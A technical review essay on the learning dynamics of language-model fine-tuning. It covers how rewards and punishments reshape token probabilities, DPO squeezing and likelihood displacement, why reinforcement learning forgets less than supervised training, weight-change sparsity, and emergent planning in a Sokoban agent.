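Positive and negative advantages affect the variety of a model's answers differently. This is easiest to see when the output vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. A push on h then changes the logit of each token v by A · (1 − p(v)) if v is the sampled token, and by −A · p(v) otherwise. Suppose three tokens start at 60, 30 and 10 percent, and training takes one step with an advantage of +1 or −1.

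| Update | Top token | Middle token | Bottom token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Reward the top token | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| Punish the top token | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% |
| Reward the bottom token | 41.3% | 27.9% | 30.8% |
| Punish the bottom token | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |

Rewarding a likely token narrows the distribution, and punishing it spreads probability over the alternatives. The effects reverse for an unlikely token. On-policy training mostly samples likely tokens, so rewards tend to reduce variety and punishments tend to preserve it. A model that usually solves its training problems will get mostly positive updates to tokens it already favours, which is one way its output distribution sharpens.

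*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that entropy, the usual measure of variety, can miss shifts in probability among the few tokens that are real candidates, because it averages over the entire vocabulary. The paper instead tracks how probability moves among the most likely tokens during training.

DPO provides some evidence on the separate roles of reward and punishment, because its loss splits into a part that raises preferred answers and a part that lowers rejected ones. In the experiments of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its targets on familiar data. The negative part had no clear effect there, but later in training it shaped behaviour on data unlike the training set. The paper suggests that this may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.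 However, DPO uses a fixed set of answers, so the two parts could have different effects when the model learns from its own samples.

### Preference pairs and the steering claim

Suppose that a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt are each a single token, y₊ and y₋. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when the two log-probabilities are subtracted:

log p(y₊) − log p(y₋) = h · (w₊ − w₋)

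The gap is linear in h, and DPO trains the model to widen it. If m is the amount by which the gap has widened since training began, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the push is

β · σ(−βm) · (w₊ − w₋)

The gradient's direction is the difference between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, whatever the probabilities of the other tokens. Its size shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05 times that difference and is still 0.027 times the difference after the probability ratio of the preferred token to the rejected one has grown 22,000-fold.

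Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude that DPO works like a single fixed steering vector. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and recorded the last hidden state on held-out prompts before and after training. The shifts were nearly parallel, and most had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. Subtracting that average from the trained model's hidden states largely restored the original behaviour. In their interpretation, DPO teaches a model how to behave without changing its beliefs.

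The algebra fixes the direction for only one pair of tokens, and a different pair has a different direction. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) make this point in *MetaSteer* and add that the formula is exact only where two longer answers first diverge. After that point, the two answers have different contexts and therefore different hidden states. DPO pushes each state along the preferred answer by β · σ(−βm) · (w_y − w̄), and each state along the rejected answer by the same expression with a minus sign. This is the policy-gradient formula with equal and opposite advantages, and it does not require thousands of such pushes to lie along a single line.

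The parallel shifts are still a real finding, but Raina and colleagues do not report how closely the average shift matches the differences between output vectors, so the link to the algebra is untested. A few very large activations could also produce high cosines if training changed them in the same way for every prompt. The subtraction experiment adds less evidence than it seems to, because if every shift is nearly equal to the average, subtracting the average must nearly restore the old hidden states and, with the output vectors frozen, the old answers too.

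There is a stronger reason to doubt that one fixed vector at the last layer fully explains what DPO does. Adding a constant vector s to h changes the logit of each token v by w_v · s in every context. If this makes "Sorry" more likely relative to "Sure" after a request for help with a crime, it does so by the same factor after a request for a soup recipe. A model that refuses one request and answers the other needs a shift that depends on the prompt. Raina and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the size of the shift vary between prompts in their final approximation. But some earlier part of the network must then determine that size, and the interesting part of what the model learned from DPO may be there. Raina and colleagues locate the change in the upper layers, from about layer 22, whereas *Alignment may be localized* traces the effect of preference training in at least one model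 to a few circuits in the middle layers.

The DPO loss can also produce changes that no single direction describes well. Jafari and colleagues used it to train small additions to the attention weights, then compared the resulting shifts with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts. The match was fairly good for broad changes such as switching language or output format. It was worse for changes such as how to develop an argument, where the right change depends on context. They acknowledge that a poor match with one steering vector does not rule out a better match with some other fixed direction. Steering is probably a good first approximation to DPO when the preference pairs all differ in the same simple way, and a worse one as the differences become more varied.

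### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO rewards only the gap between two answers' log-probabilities, so both answers can become less likely while the loss improves. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −10 to −14 and the rejected answer's falls from −12 to −20, the gap grows from 2 to 6, but the preferred answer becomes about 55 times less likely. The probability that these two answers lost must have moved to other answers.

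One explanation is that punishing the rejected answer can also make other answers less likely. In the table above, punishing the bottom token also lowered the middle token from 30 to 26 percent, although training didn't target it directly. The top token gained the probability that both lost. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how individual training examples change a network's predictions, analyses this as the squeezing effect. In a simplified model with fixed hidden states, a negative update always lowers the punished token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability when the distribution has a sharp peak, and they lose more when the punished token was already improbable. For example, if four tokens start at 90, 5, 4 and 1 percent, one negative step on the last token more than halves the probabilities of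 both middle tokens.

Language models usually have sharply peaked distributions, and the rejected answers in off-policy data are often improbable under the model in training. Squeezing is strong under these conditions. In DPO runs on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, preferred answers, rejected answers and paraphrases of both lost probability over training. Probability shifted to whichever token was already most likely at each position. In one run, the summed log-probability of those top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The top tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and squeezing may contribute to the repeated phrases that some models produce after DPO. More supervised training before DPO made the distribution more peaked and the answers' probabilities fall faster.

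On this account, the remedy is to avoid punishing answers that are already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process both images and text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model would hardly ever give, because the DPO loss does not shrink their updates enough. On-policy rejected answers cause less squeezing because they are usually probable already. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives this as a reason that on-policy DPO tends to outperform the off-policy version, a result that *3D-Properties* (2024) also reports. The thesis also tests a fix that takes less compute, running supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers then start out more probable, and other answers lose probability more slowly.

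At the point where two answers diverge, the preferred and rejected tokens share a hidden state, so w̄ cancels and the push is w₊ − w₋. The preferred token can still lose probability there. Squeezing cannot explain this loss, which comes from the output vectors.

Suppose that "No" has the output vector (−1, 1), "Never" has (−2, 0) and "Yes" has (1, 1), and that h starts at (−1, 3). The probabilities are then 79 percent for "No" and 11 percent each for the other two. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes h along (−1, 1) − (−2, 0) = (1, 1), which is also the output vector of "Yes". After a step of that length, h is (0, 4), and "No" and "Yes" have about 50 percent each. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" by a much wider margin, as intended, but "No" has lost 29 percentage points to "Yes". This happened because subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removed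 the negative meaning they share.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this in real models and called it likelihood displacement. They trained three models on one prompt at a time, and in each prompt the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. At its lowest, the preferred token's probability was 21 to 96 percentage points below where it started. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 to 1 percent and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98 to 39 percent, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". Other cases were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99 to 3 percent, but the tokens that gained notably were variants such as lowercase "yes".

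Their theory explains the pattern. The preferred token loses more when its output vector has a large dot product with that of the rejected token, and when other likely tokens have output vectors that point along the difference between the two. For longer answers, the similarity of the hidden states matters as well. Razin and colleagues measure it with a score called CHES. If H₊ is the sum of the last hidden states over the positions of the preferred answer, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer, then

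CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

They divided preference data into subsets by this score and trained a separate model on each. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the subsets' ranking by score exactly matched their ranking by severity of displacement. Training on high-scoring pairs made the preferred answers much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. Earlier work had proposed that displacement depends on the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that number had almost no predictive value. The effect of a preference on a model therefore depends on both what the two answers say and how the model already represents them.

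Displacement can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to unsafe prompts from two models that already refused most such requests, then used DPO to try to make them refuse more. For over 70 percent of prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Using on-policy pairs, the remedy for squeezing, therefore did not prevent displacement. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead.

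Squeezing and displacement often occur together, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats them as one effect. Distinguishing them is still useful because penalizing only probable answers helps with squeezing, while displacement calls for pairs that differ more clearly. DPO often improves how well models follow instructions despite these effects, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in ordinary use. It is more of a concern with refusals, because the most likely alternative to one refusal may be a harmful answer.

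### The supervised pull

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula as policy-gradient training, with the advantage fixed at 1 and a token y from the dataset in place of a sample:

push on h = w_y − w̄

In the three-token example, supervised training on token a gives a push of (1, −1/3, 0). The expected push from the reward was (1/3, −1/9, 0), which has the same direction and a third of the size. Whenever exactly one token is correct, the expected push from a 0-or-1 reward is the supervised push multiplied by the model's current probability for that token. If that probability is one in a thousand, the supervised push is a thousand times larger.

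Supervised training can therefore teach an answer that the model would almost never have produced. But it also makes a large update at every token the model was unlikely to produce, including those that differ only in style and don't affect correctness. When several answers are correct, a reward reinforces each in proportion to how often the model already gives it, which favours solutions close to the model's starting behaviour, whereas supervised training pulls the model towards whichever answer the dataset contains, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

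The supervised push also directly raises the probability of the answer it trains on, because it has no rejected answer to move away from. In the "No" and "Never" example, the push is small at first, about (−0.11, 0.11), because "No" already has a probability of 79 percent. Once the DPO step has made "Yes" as likely as "No", the supervised push grows to about (−0.98, 0.01) and points away from "Yes". Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss should therefore counteract displacement as it develops. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, adding this term prevented the fall in refusal rates, though removing the near-identical pairs raised refusals further.

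## Why training on a model's own samples usually changes it little

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can produce quite different models from the same pretrained model, even when both reach the same score on a new task. Supervised fine-tuning often makes the model lose some of its earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting, while reinforcement learning usually causes much less of this loss. Researchers have looked for the reason in output probabilities, weights and representations. They disagree about whether the difference comes from the algorithm, from training on the model's own samples, or just from how much training changes the model.

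### The nearest solution

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained OpenVLA-7B, which controls a robot arm, to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. The supervised runs on mathematics and chemistry copied correct answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers ran each method dozens of times with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each could reach between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. As the language model improved at the new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised training. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised training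 came with a sharp drop in those scores.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, measured only on prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = average, over answers y from π₀, of log π₀(y) − log π(y)

Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so it becomes large when training makes that model's common answers very unlikely. The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's answers instead.

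To test the relation where training could run to completion, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. A curve fitted to the forward KL accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the supervised and reinforcement learning runs lay on the same curve. In the language-model experiments the figure was lower, at 71 percent, which they attribute to noise in the estimates.

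The parity task has many perfect solutions, some much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose the network gives each even digit a probability of 12 percent and each odd digit 8 percent when shown a picture of a 4. Removing the odd digits and rescaling gives each even digit 20 percent. The KL divergence between this solution and the starting network, in the direction used by the KL penalty, is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Training on a supervised dataset that labels every picture of an even digit "0" leads to a policy (a distribution over answers) that is just as accurate but has a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.12.

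Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized version of policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward converges on the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting model, among those that always answer correctly. Each round removes the wrong answers from the current distribution, rescales the rest, and fits the network to the result. They call this tendency towards nearby solutions "RL's Razor".

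The proof assumes that the set of policies the network can represent has a simple geometric form, which real networks generally lack, and that each round fits its target almost exactly. Actual training takes small steps. When two answers are correct, a small step tends to raise the probability of the likelier one more, which sharpens the output beyond what the nearest solution requires. This may be one reason that reinforcement learning was not the best method in the parity experiment. An "oracle" run, which used ordinary supervised training on labels drawn from the nearest perfect distribution for each image, forgot less. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning trade-off.

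The supervised push on the last hidden state, w_y − w̄, suggests why training a model on its own fresh samples changes it little. When the model samples y from its current probabilities, w_y averages to w̄, so the push from fresh, unfiltered samples averages to zero. Keeping only the correct samples adds a push that fades as accuracy approaches 100 percent. With a fixed dataset, the push continues until the model reproduces those particular answers, even if it was already answering every question correctly in different words.

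### Fresh samples and stale ones

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in several ways, and the main comparison in *RL's Razor* changed them all at once. Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods to separate the effect of training on the model's own samples from the effect of training against wrong answers. Their 1–0 Reinforce method trains on the current model's samples but ignores the wrong ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO, uses wrong answers but takes all its answers from other models. On the chemistry questions, SimPO behaved like supervised training, while 1–0 Reinforce forgot roughly as little as GRPO, so training against wrong answers does not explain why GRPO forgot so little.

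Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on another model's answers to the knowledge questions, its accuracy on them rose by 11.1 points, but its average on other tasks fell by 38.5. GRPO raised accuracy on the knowledge questions by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

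Their most informative run, Self-SFT, trained the model on its own correct answers, generated once before training. The model still forgot heavily in many cases. When the researchers had the model generate new answers at the start of each epoch, supervised training reached similar or better target accuracy with little or no forgetting. Apparently, a model's own answers protect it from forgetting only if it regenerates them as it changes.

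| Method | Source of the answers | Trains on wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | No | Little |
| Supervised, refreshed each epoch | Model at the start of the epoch | No | None to mild |
| Self-SFT | Starting model | No | Often severe |
| Ordinary supervised training | Another model | No | Often severe |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Similar to supervised training |

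Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which changed forgetting little except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Forgetting also stayed low when they replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each answer with the rest of its group. This second result is weaker evidence, because models trained with REINFORCE learned much less on some tasks and so had less opportunity to forget. On Countdown, REINFORCE raised the Llama model's accuracy by 7.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 60.4.

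The two groups disagree about how well KL predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting, so a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 71 percent in *RL's Razor*, which comes from a curved fit. Pooling the tasks also weakens the correlation, because the KL values for Countdown were far larger than those for the knowledge questions. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown without any forgetting. After Self-SFT on the knowledge questions, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a KL of just 3.0, but its performance on other tasks fell by 14 points.

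Comparing methods within a single task avoids that problem. Forward KL then separates reinforcement learning from supervised training well, but it still ranks supervised runs poorly. Chen and colleagues give figures for two models on three tasks. In all six cases, GRPO had the smallest KL and forgot the least. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six cases.

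Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on two simulations. In the first, a single bell curve stood for the whole model, and supervised training lost slightly less of its overlap with the old behaviour (0.64) than reinforcement learning did (0.70). This fits the intuition that supervised training keeps old behaviour by spreading probability widely, since it penalizes a model for giving too little probability to any target answer, while reinforcement learning concentrates on answers that already do well and abandons the rest. The second simulation used two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first almost untouched, while supervised training drew probability away from the old curve to cover the target and lost 0.12 of its overlap. A language model has many separate behaviours, so the second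 simulation is probably the better analogy, though two curves on a line can't establish what happens in a network whose behaviours share weights.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had changed only about 5 to 30 percent of the parameters, while supervised training had changed 85 to 94 percent. The parameters that reinforcement learning changed were scattered through nearly every weight matrix, and the updates had almost full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. Training only those parameters, with all the others frozen, produced nearly the same model as training all of them.

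The share of weights left unchanged depended more on the data than on the algorithm. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct samples left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81.4 percent unchanged in a model that had already received supervised training on similar data, but only about 7 percent in Zephyr-7B-Beta, which had not. The KL penalty made little difference in GRPO, which left 69.8 percent unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it.

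But much of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. The bfloat16 format keeps seven binary digits of a number's fraction, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Around 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight of that size has to move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of one millionth, this can take about sixty steps in the same direction. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so they missed some real changes in very small weights.

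Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test suited to the number format. RLVR still left more stored weights unchanged than supervised training did (36 to 92 percent, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent), though the figures for some recent models were lower than the earlier count would suggest. When they raised the learning rate so that small updates became large enough to register, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that switching to the more precise float32 format removed the sparsity without changing the model's performance. Unchanged weights therefore can't be the reason that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities.

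Zhu and colleagues argue that more explanation is needed, because training software often accumulates updates in float32, yet some weights still move much less than others. Five runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, for pairs of runs, the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The researchers propose that three "gates" determine where visible changes appear.

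The KL anchor limits the length of each step. If a small update changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K, then the change in the weights, Δ, satisfies approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is the output's lowest sensitivity to weight changes among the directions in which the update moves. Cutting K to a quarter halves the limit. On-policy training keeps K small because it only reweights answers the model already gives, and clipping keeps it small even without a KL penalty. The limit applies to one step, so it doesn't bound the distance that thousands of steps can cover.

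Model geometry, the second gate, determines the direction of the update. Any weight matrix factors into W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the matching columns of U are output directions, and the singular values in Σ are how much the matrix stretches each input direction. The principal directions have the largest singular values and tend to affect the output most, so a given KL budget allows smaller changes along them than along other directions. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR rotated the principal directions only slightly and left the singular values nearly unchanged, while supervised training altered both more. They also identified each matrix's "principal weights", the entries that are largest when the matrix is rebuilt from its principal directions alone, and found that RLVR changed these less often than expected by chance.

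Precision, the third gate, hides the smallest updates. It also complicates the evidence for the second gate, because principal weights tend to be large, and large weights in bfloat16 need larger updates before their stored values change. Low-precision storage alone could therefore make training appear to avoid principal weights. Zhu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on counting changes. When they let training update only the principal half of the weights, the model moved away from its start slowly and learned worst. When they let it update only non-principal or small weights, about 70 percent of the total, training closely followed an unrestricted run. Repeating the test in float32 would show how much of this difference is due to precision.

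Their rotation test examined whether the pretrained weights determine where updates go. In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated the internal coordinates of the attention weights, and in one of the two they also reordered the attention heads. They made compensating changes to keep the network's function the same. After RLVR, the changed weights in those two layers overlapped with those of an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while overlap in the untouched layers stayed high. This rules out the idea that updates concentrate at certain positions in a matrix regardless of the weights. It supports the claim about principal directions less strongly, because swapping two attention heads should also swap their updates, which would lower the overlap even if those directions had no special effect on training.

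### What happens to the representations

Small weight changes can have large effects on hidden activity, and large ones can cancel out, so representations have to be measured directly. Shenfeld and colleagues ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, then compared their representations with the starting model's, using a version of CKA that compares only close neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training. Since the paragraphs were unrelated to the training task, the supervised runs must have changed representations that the task did not require changing.

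Representational change still predicted forgetting poorly. In the parity network, the distance that activations moved accounted for only 52 to 55 percent of the variation in forgetting, because the two kinds of training could cause different amounts of forgetting for the same movement.

The mathematics-trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that Huan and colleagues studied provide similar evidence. On tasks that need little reasoning, the size of the shift in the principal-component average did not predict the damage to performance. Reinforcement learning shifted this average almost as far as supervised training on reasoning traces did, yet the average score on these tasks rose from 45.7 to 53.2 after reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 after supervised training. A second supervised model, trained on answers without long reasoning, shifted about three times as far as the first supervised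 model but scored higher, at 29.0.

Output probabilities were a better guide. On an instruction-following benchmark, KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised training on the shorter answers. Huan and colleagues also looked for tokens whose rank among the base model's predictions had shifted. For a request to write a resignation email, the reinforcement learning model had 14 such tokens, while a supervised model had 158, many of them words from mathematical reasoning such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

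Some of what benchmarks measure as forgetting may therefore be a model applying a habit from training in the wrong setting. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues report that after supervised training on Countdown, an arithmetic game, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6 percent to zero. After reinforcement learning, it stayed at 42.0 percent. The supervised training seems unlikely to have erased everything the model needs for conversation. More plausibly, the model now answered every prompt in a format suited to Countdown, in which case much of its old knowledge would still be there but unused.

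A card-game study tests whether reinforcement learning can undo such damage. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B to combine four cards into a sum that makes 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test of generalization they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in supervised training and then declined, even as accuracy under the original rule kept rising. An earlier version of the study, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for each stage:

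| Model | Early supervised peak | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Reinforcement learning recovered about three-quarters of what Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but neither model exceeded its early peak. Comparing only the last two columns would make it look as if reinforcement learning had taught the models to generalize. Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with broader mathematical training. Qwen-2.5-7B's average accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell from a peak of 55.26 percent to 51.11 after more supervised training, then rose to 54.64 after reinforcement learning.

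Forgetting and recovery both followed rotations of the weight matrices' singular vectors (the columns of U and V), while the singular values (Σ) hardly changed at any stage. A layer's output lies along the columns of U, so rotating them can move a distinction to directions that later layers process differently. In the earlier version of the study, restoring the original vectors for the top 20 percent of singular values, or for the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70 to 80 percent of the model's performance under the changed rule. Giving the reinforcement learning version of Llama the supervised model's singular vectors lowered its accuracy from 16.2 to 10.6 percent, but the same swap in Qwen lowered accuracy only from 19.8 to 19.0 percent.

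These interventions are weaker evidence about rotation than they appear. If the singular values hardly change, restoring all the old singular vectors almost restores the old weight matrix, so the old behaviour should return regardless of what had gone wrong. The partial restorations are more informative because they locate much of the damage in the leading directions or the early layers. The amount of rotation also doesn't distinguish supervised training from reinforcement learning. In the earlier version, the angles after each were almost the same, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller rotations that Zhu and colleagues measured under RLVR. In the card game, the direction of rotation seems to matter instead.

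### What protects the model, and when it fails

The choice of algorithm is the weakest explanation. Supervised training can match reinforcement learning when its answers are freshly sampled from the model, and beat it when its labels come from the nearest solution. On-policy data, meaning samples from the model being trained, is a better-supported explanation. But two studies of distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token, suggest that such data isn't enough to keep the change small and may not be necessary.

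*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses an on-policy method in which the model samples its own answers and a copy of the model with extra context acts as the teacher. The model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which may not be the closest to its own that achieve the same success rate. The paper proves that matching them adds KL drift beyond what the task requires. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the samples and the learning rate separately, and found that the learning rate had the larger effect on forgetting. At equal learning rates, off-policy distillation caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy distillation in nearly every comparison. With a suitable loss, a low learning rate gave top performance on the new task without harming old abilities.

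Chen and colleagues had found the opposite for ordinary supervised training. A learning rate low enough to limit forgetting also kept the model from reaching the same target score, even after more epochs. The two results may be compatible. A teacher's full distribution provides information about every plausible next token, so a model can learn from small updates, whereas training on a single written answer treats one token as correct and all the others as wrong.

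Taken together, the evidence best supports the view that what matters is how far the model moves during training, and that fresh samples reliably keep that distance short. Choosing which distance to measure is difficult. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an old task is bounded by the KL divergence between the old and new models on that task's own inputs. The usual penalty and *RL's Razor* both measure divergence on the new task, which is only a proxy for divergence on the old one. The proxy works when new and old prompts are similar enough for changes on one to reflect changes on the other. When they aren't, one would expect it to rank supervised runs poorly, as Chen and colleagues found.

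A high learning rate should weaken the protection most directly, because it makes every step larger. Zhu and colleagues saw this with PiSSA, which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, starting along the matrix's principal directions. At the higher learning rates such add-ons usually need, reinforcement learning with PiSSA often collapsed early, while the same training with a standard add-on was more stable.

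Small steps can add up over a long run. Among the models that Zhu and colleagues trace to the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, three trained on mathematics or code kept 45 to 54 percent of their stored weights unchanged. Two from a project that trained for over 3,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks kept 36 and 38 percent. The two groups differ in both training length and variety of data, and length alone doesn't determine how many weights change, since Mukherjee and colleagues found 86 percent unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after about 8,000 steps.

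The distance between a model's current behavior and the target matters even when every sample is fresh. In the two-curve simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the model already did. In a related result from the card game, reinforcement learning could repair only models from a middle stretch of supervised training, when they solved roughly 40 to 80 percent of the training problems. If the model had too little skill at the task to begin with, reinforcement learning could even lower its performance on other tests.

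Larger models may lose less of their existing ability when training moves them a given distance from where they started. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the starting model grew, but less steeply in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such benefit when they compared supervised training at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started out better, but lost as much of their old abilities in reaching high accuracy on the new task. In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that maps images and instructions to actions on one task after another, and found little forgetting. That result depended on several ingredients, including reinforcement learning, and removing any one of them brought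 catastrophic forgetting back.

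## How representations form and collapse in networks trained on reward from scratch

Reward training tends to change a pretrained language model only slightly, partly because the model can already solve some of the problems it trains on. An agent that starts from random weights has no useful representations, so it must learn every distinction it needs. Some agents trained this way have developed detailed internal plans, while others, trained with standard algorithms on standard games, have ended up unable to tell one screen from another.

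### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game through reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game in which to try out moves. Each of its three main layers carries activations over from one moment to the next and keeps a separate vector of 32 activations for every square of the 8-by-8 grid.

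The researchers guessed that the agent might represent, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right or never). Neither is visible on the board, since both depend on what the agent does later. A linear probe given the 32 activations at a single square predicted both far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the board probe a lot but the activation probe only a little. The agent therefore seems to store each step of its plan at the square where the step will happen.

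To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

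| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely, so the box result in the first layer is fairly weak evidence. The third-layer results are hard to explain unless the agent uses the plan.

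The agent's plans also improve when it has extra computation before acting. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, its layers had 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately over those rounds. The agent extended its plans forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million moves, agents that represented the two concepts more clearly also solved more additional levels when given extra computation.

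The architecture probably helped, because it keeps a vector for every square, which makes a map easy to store. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different architecture and in a second game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Earlier work had found human concepts in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network learns from more than a bare reward, because it is trained both to predict the result of each game and to match the moves preferred by a tree search that it guides. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied linear probes to all 20 network blocks at many points during a million training steps. Using positions from human games, they looked for concepts that chess programmers had already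 written down, such as threats, mobility and king safety.

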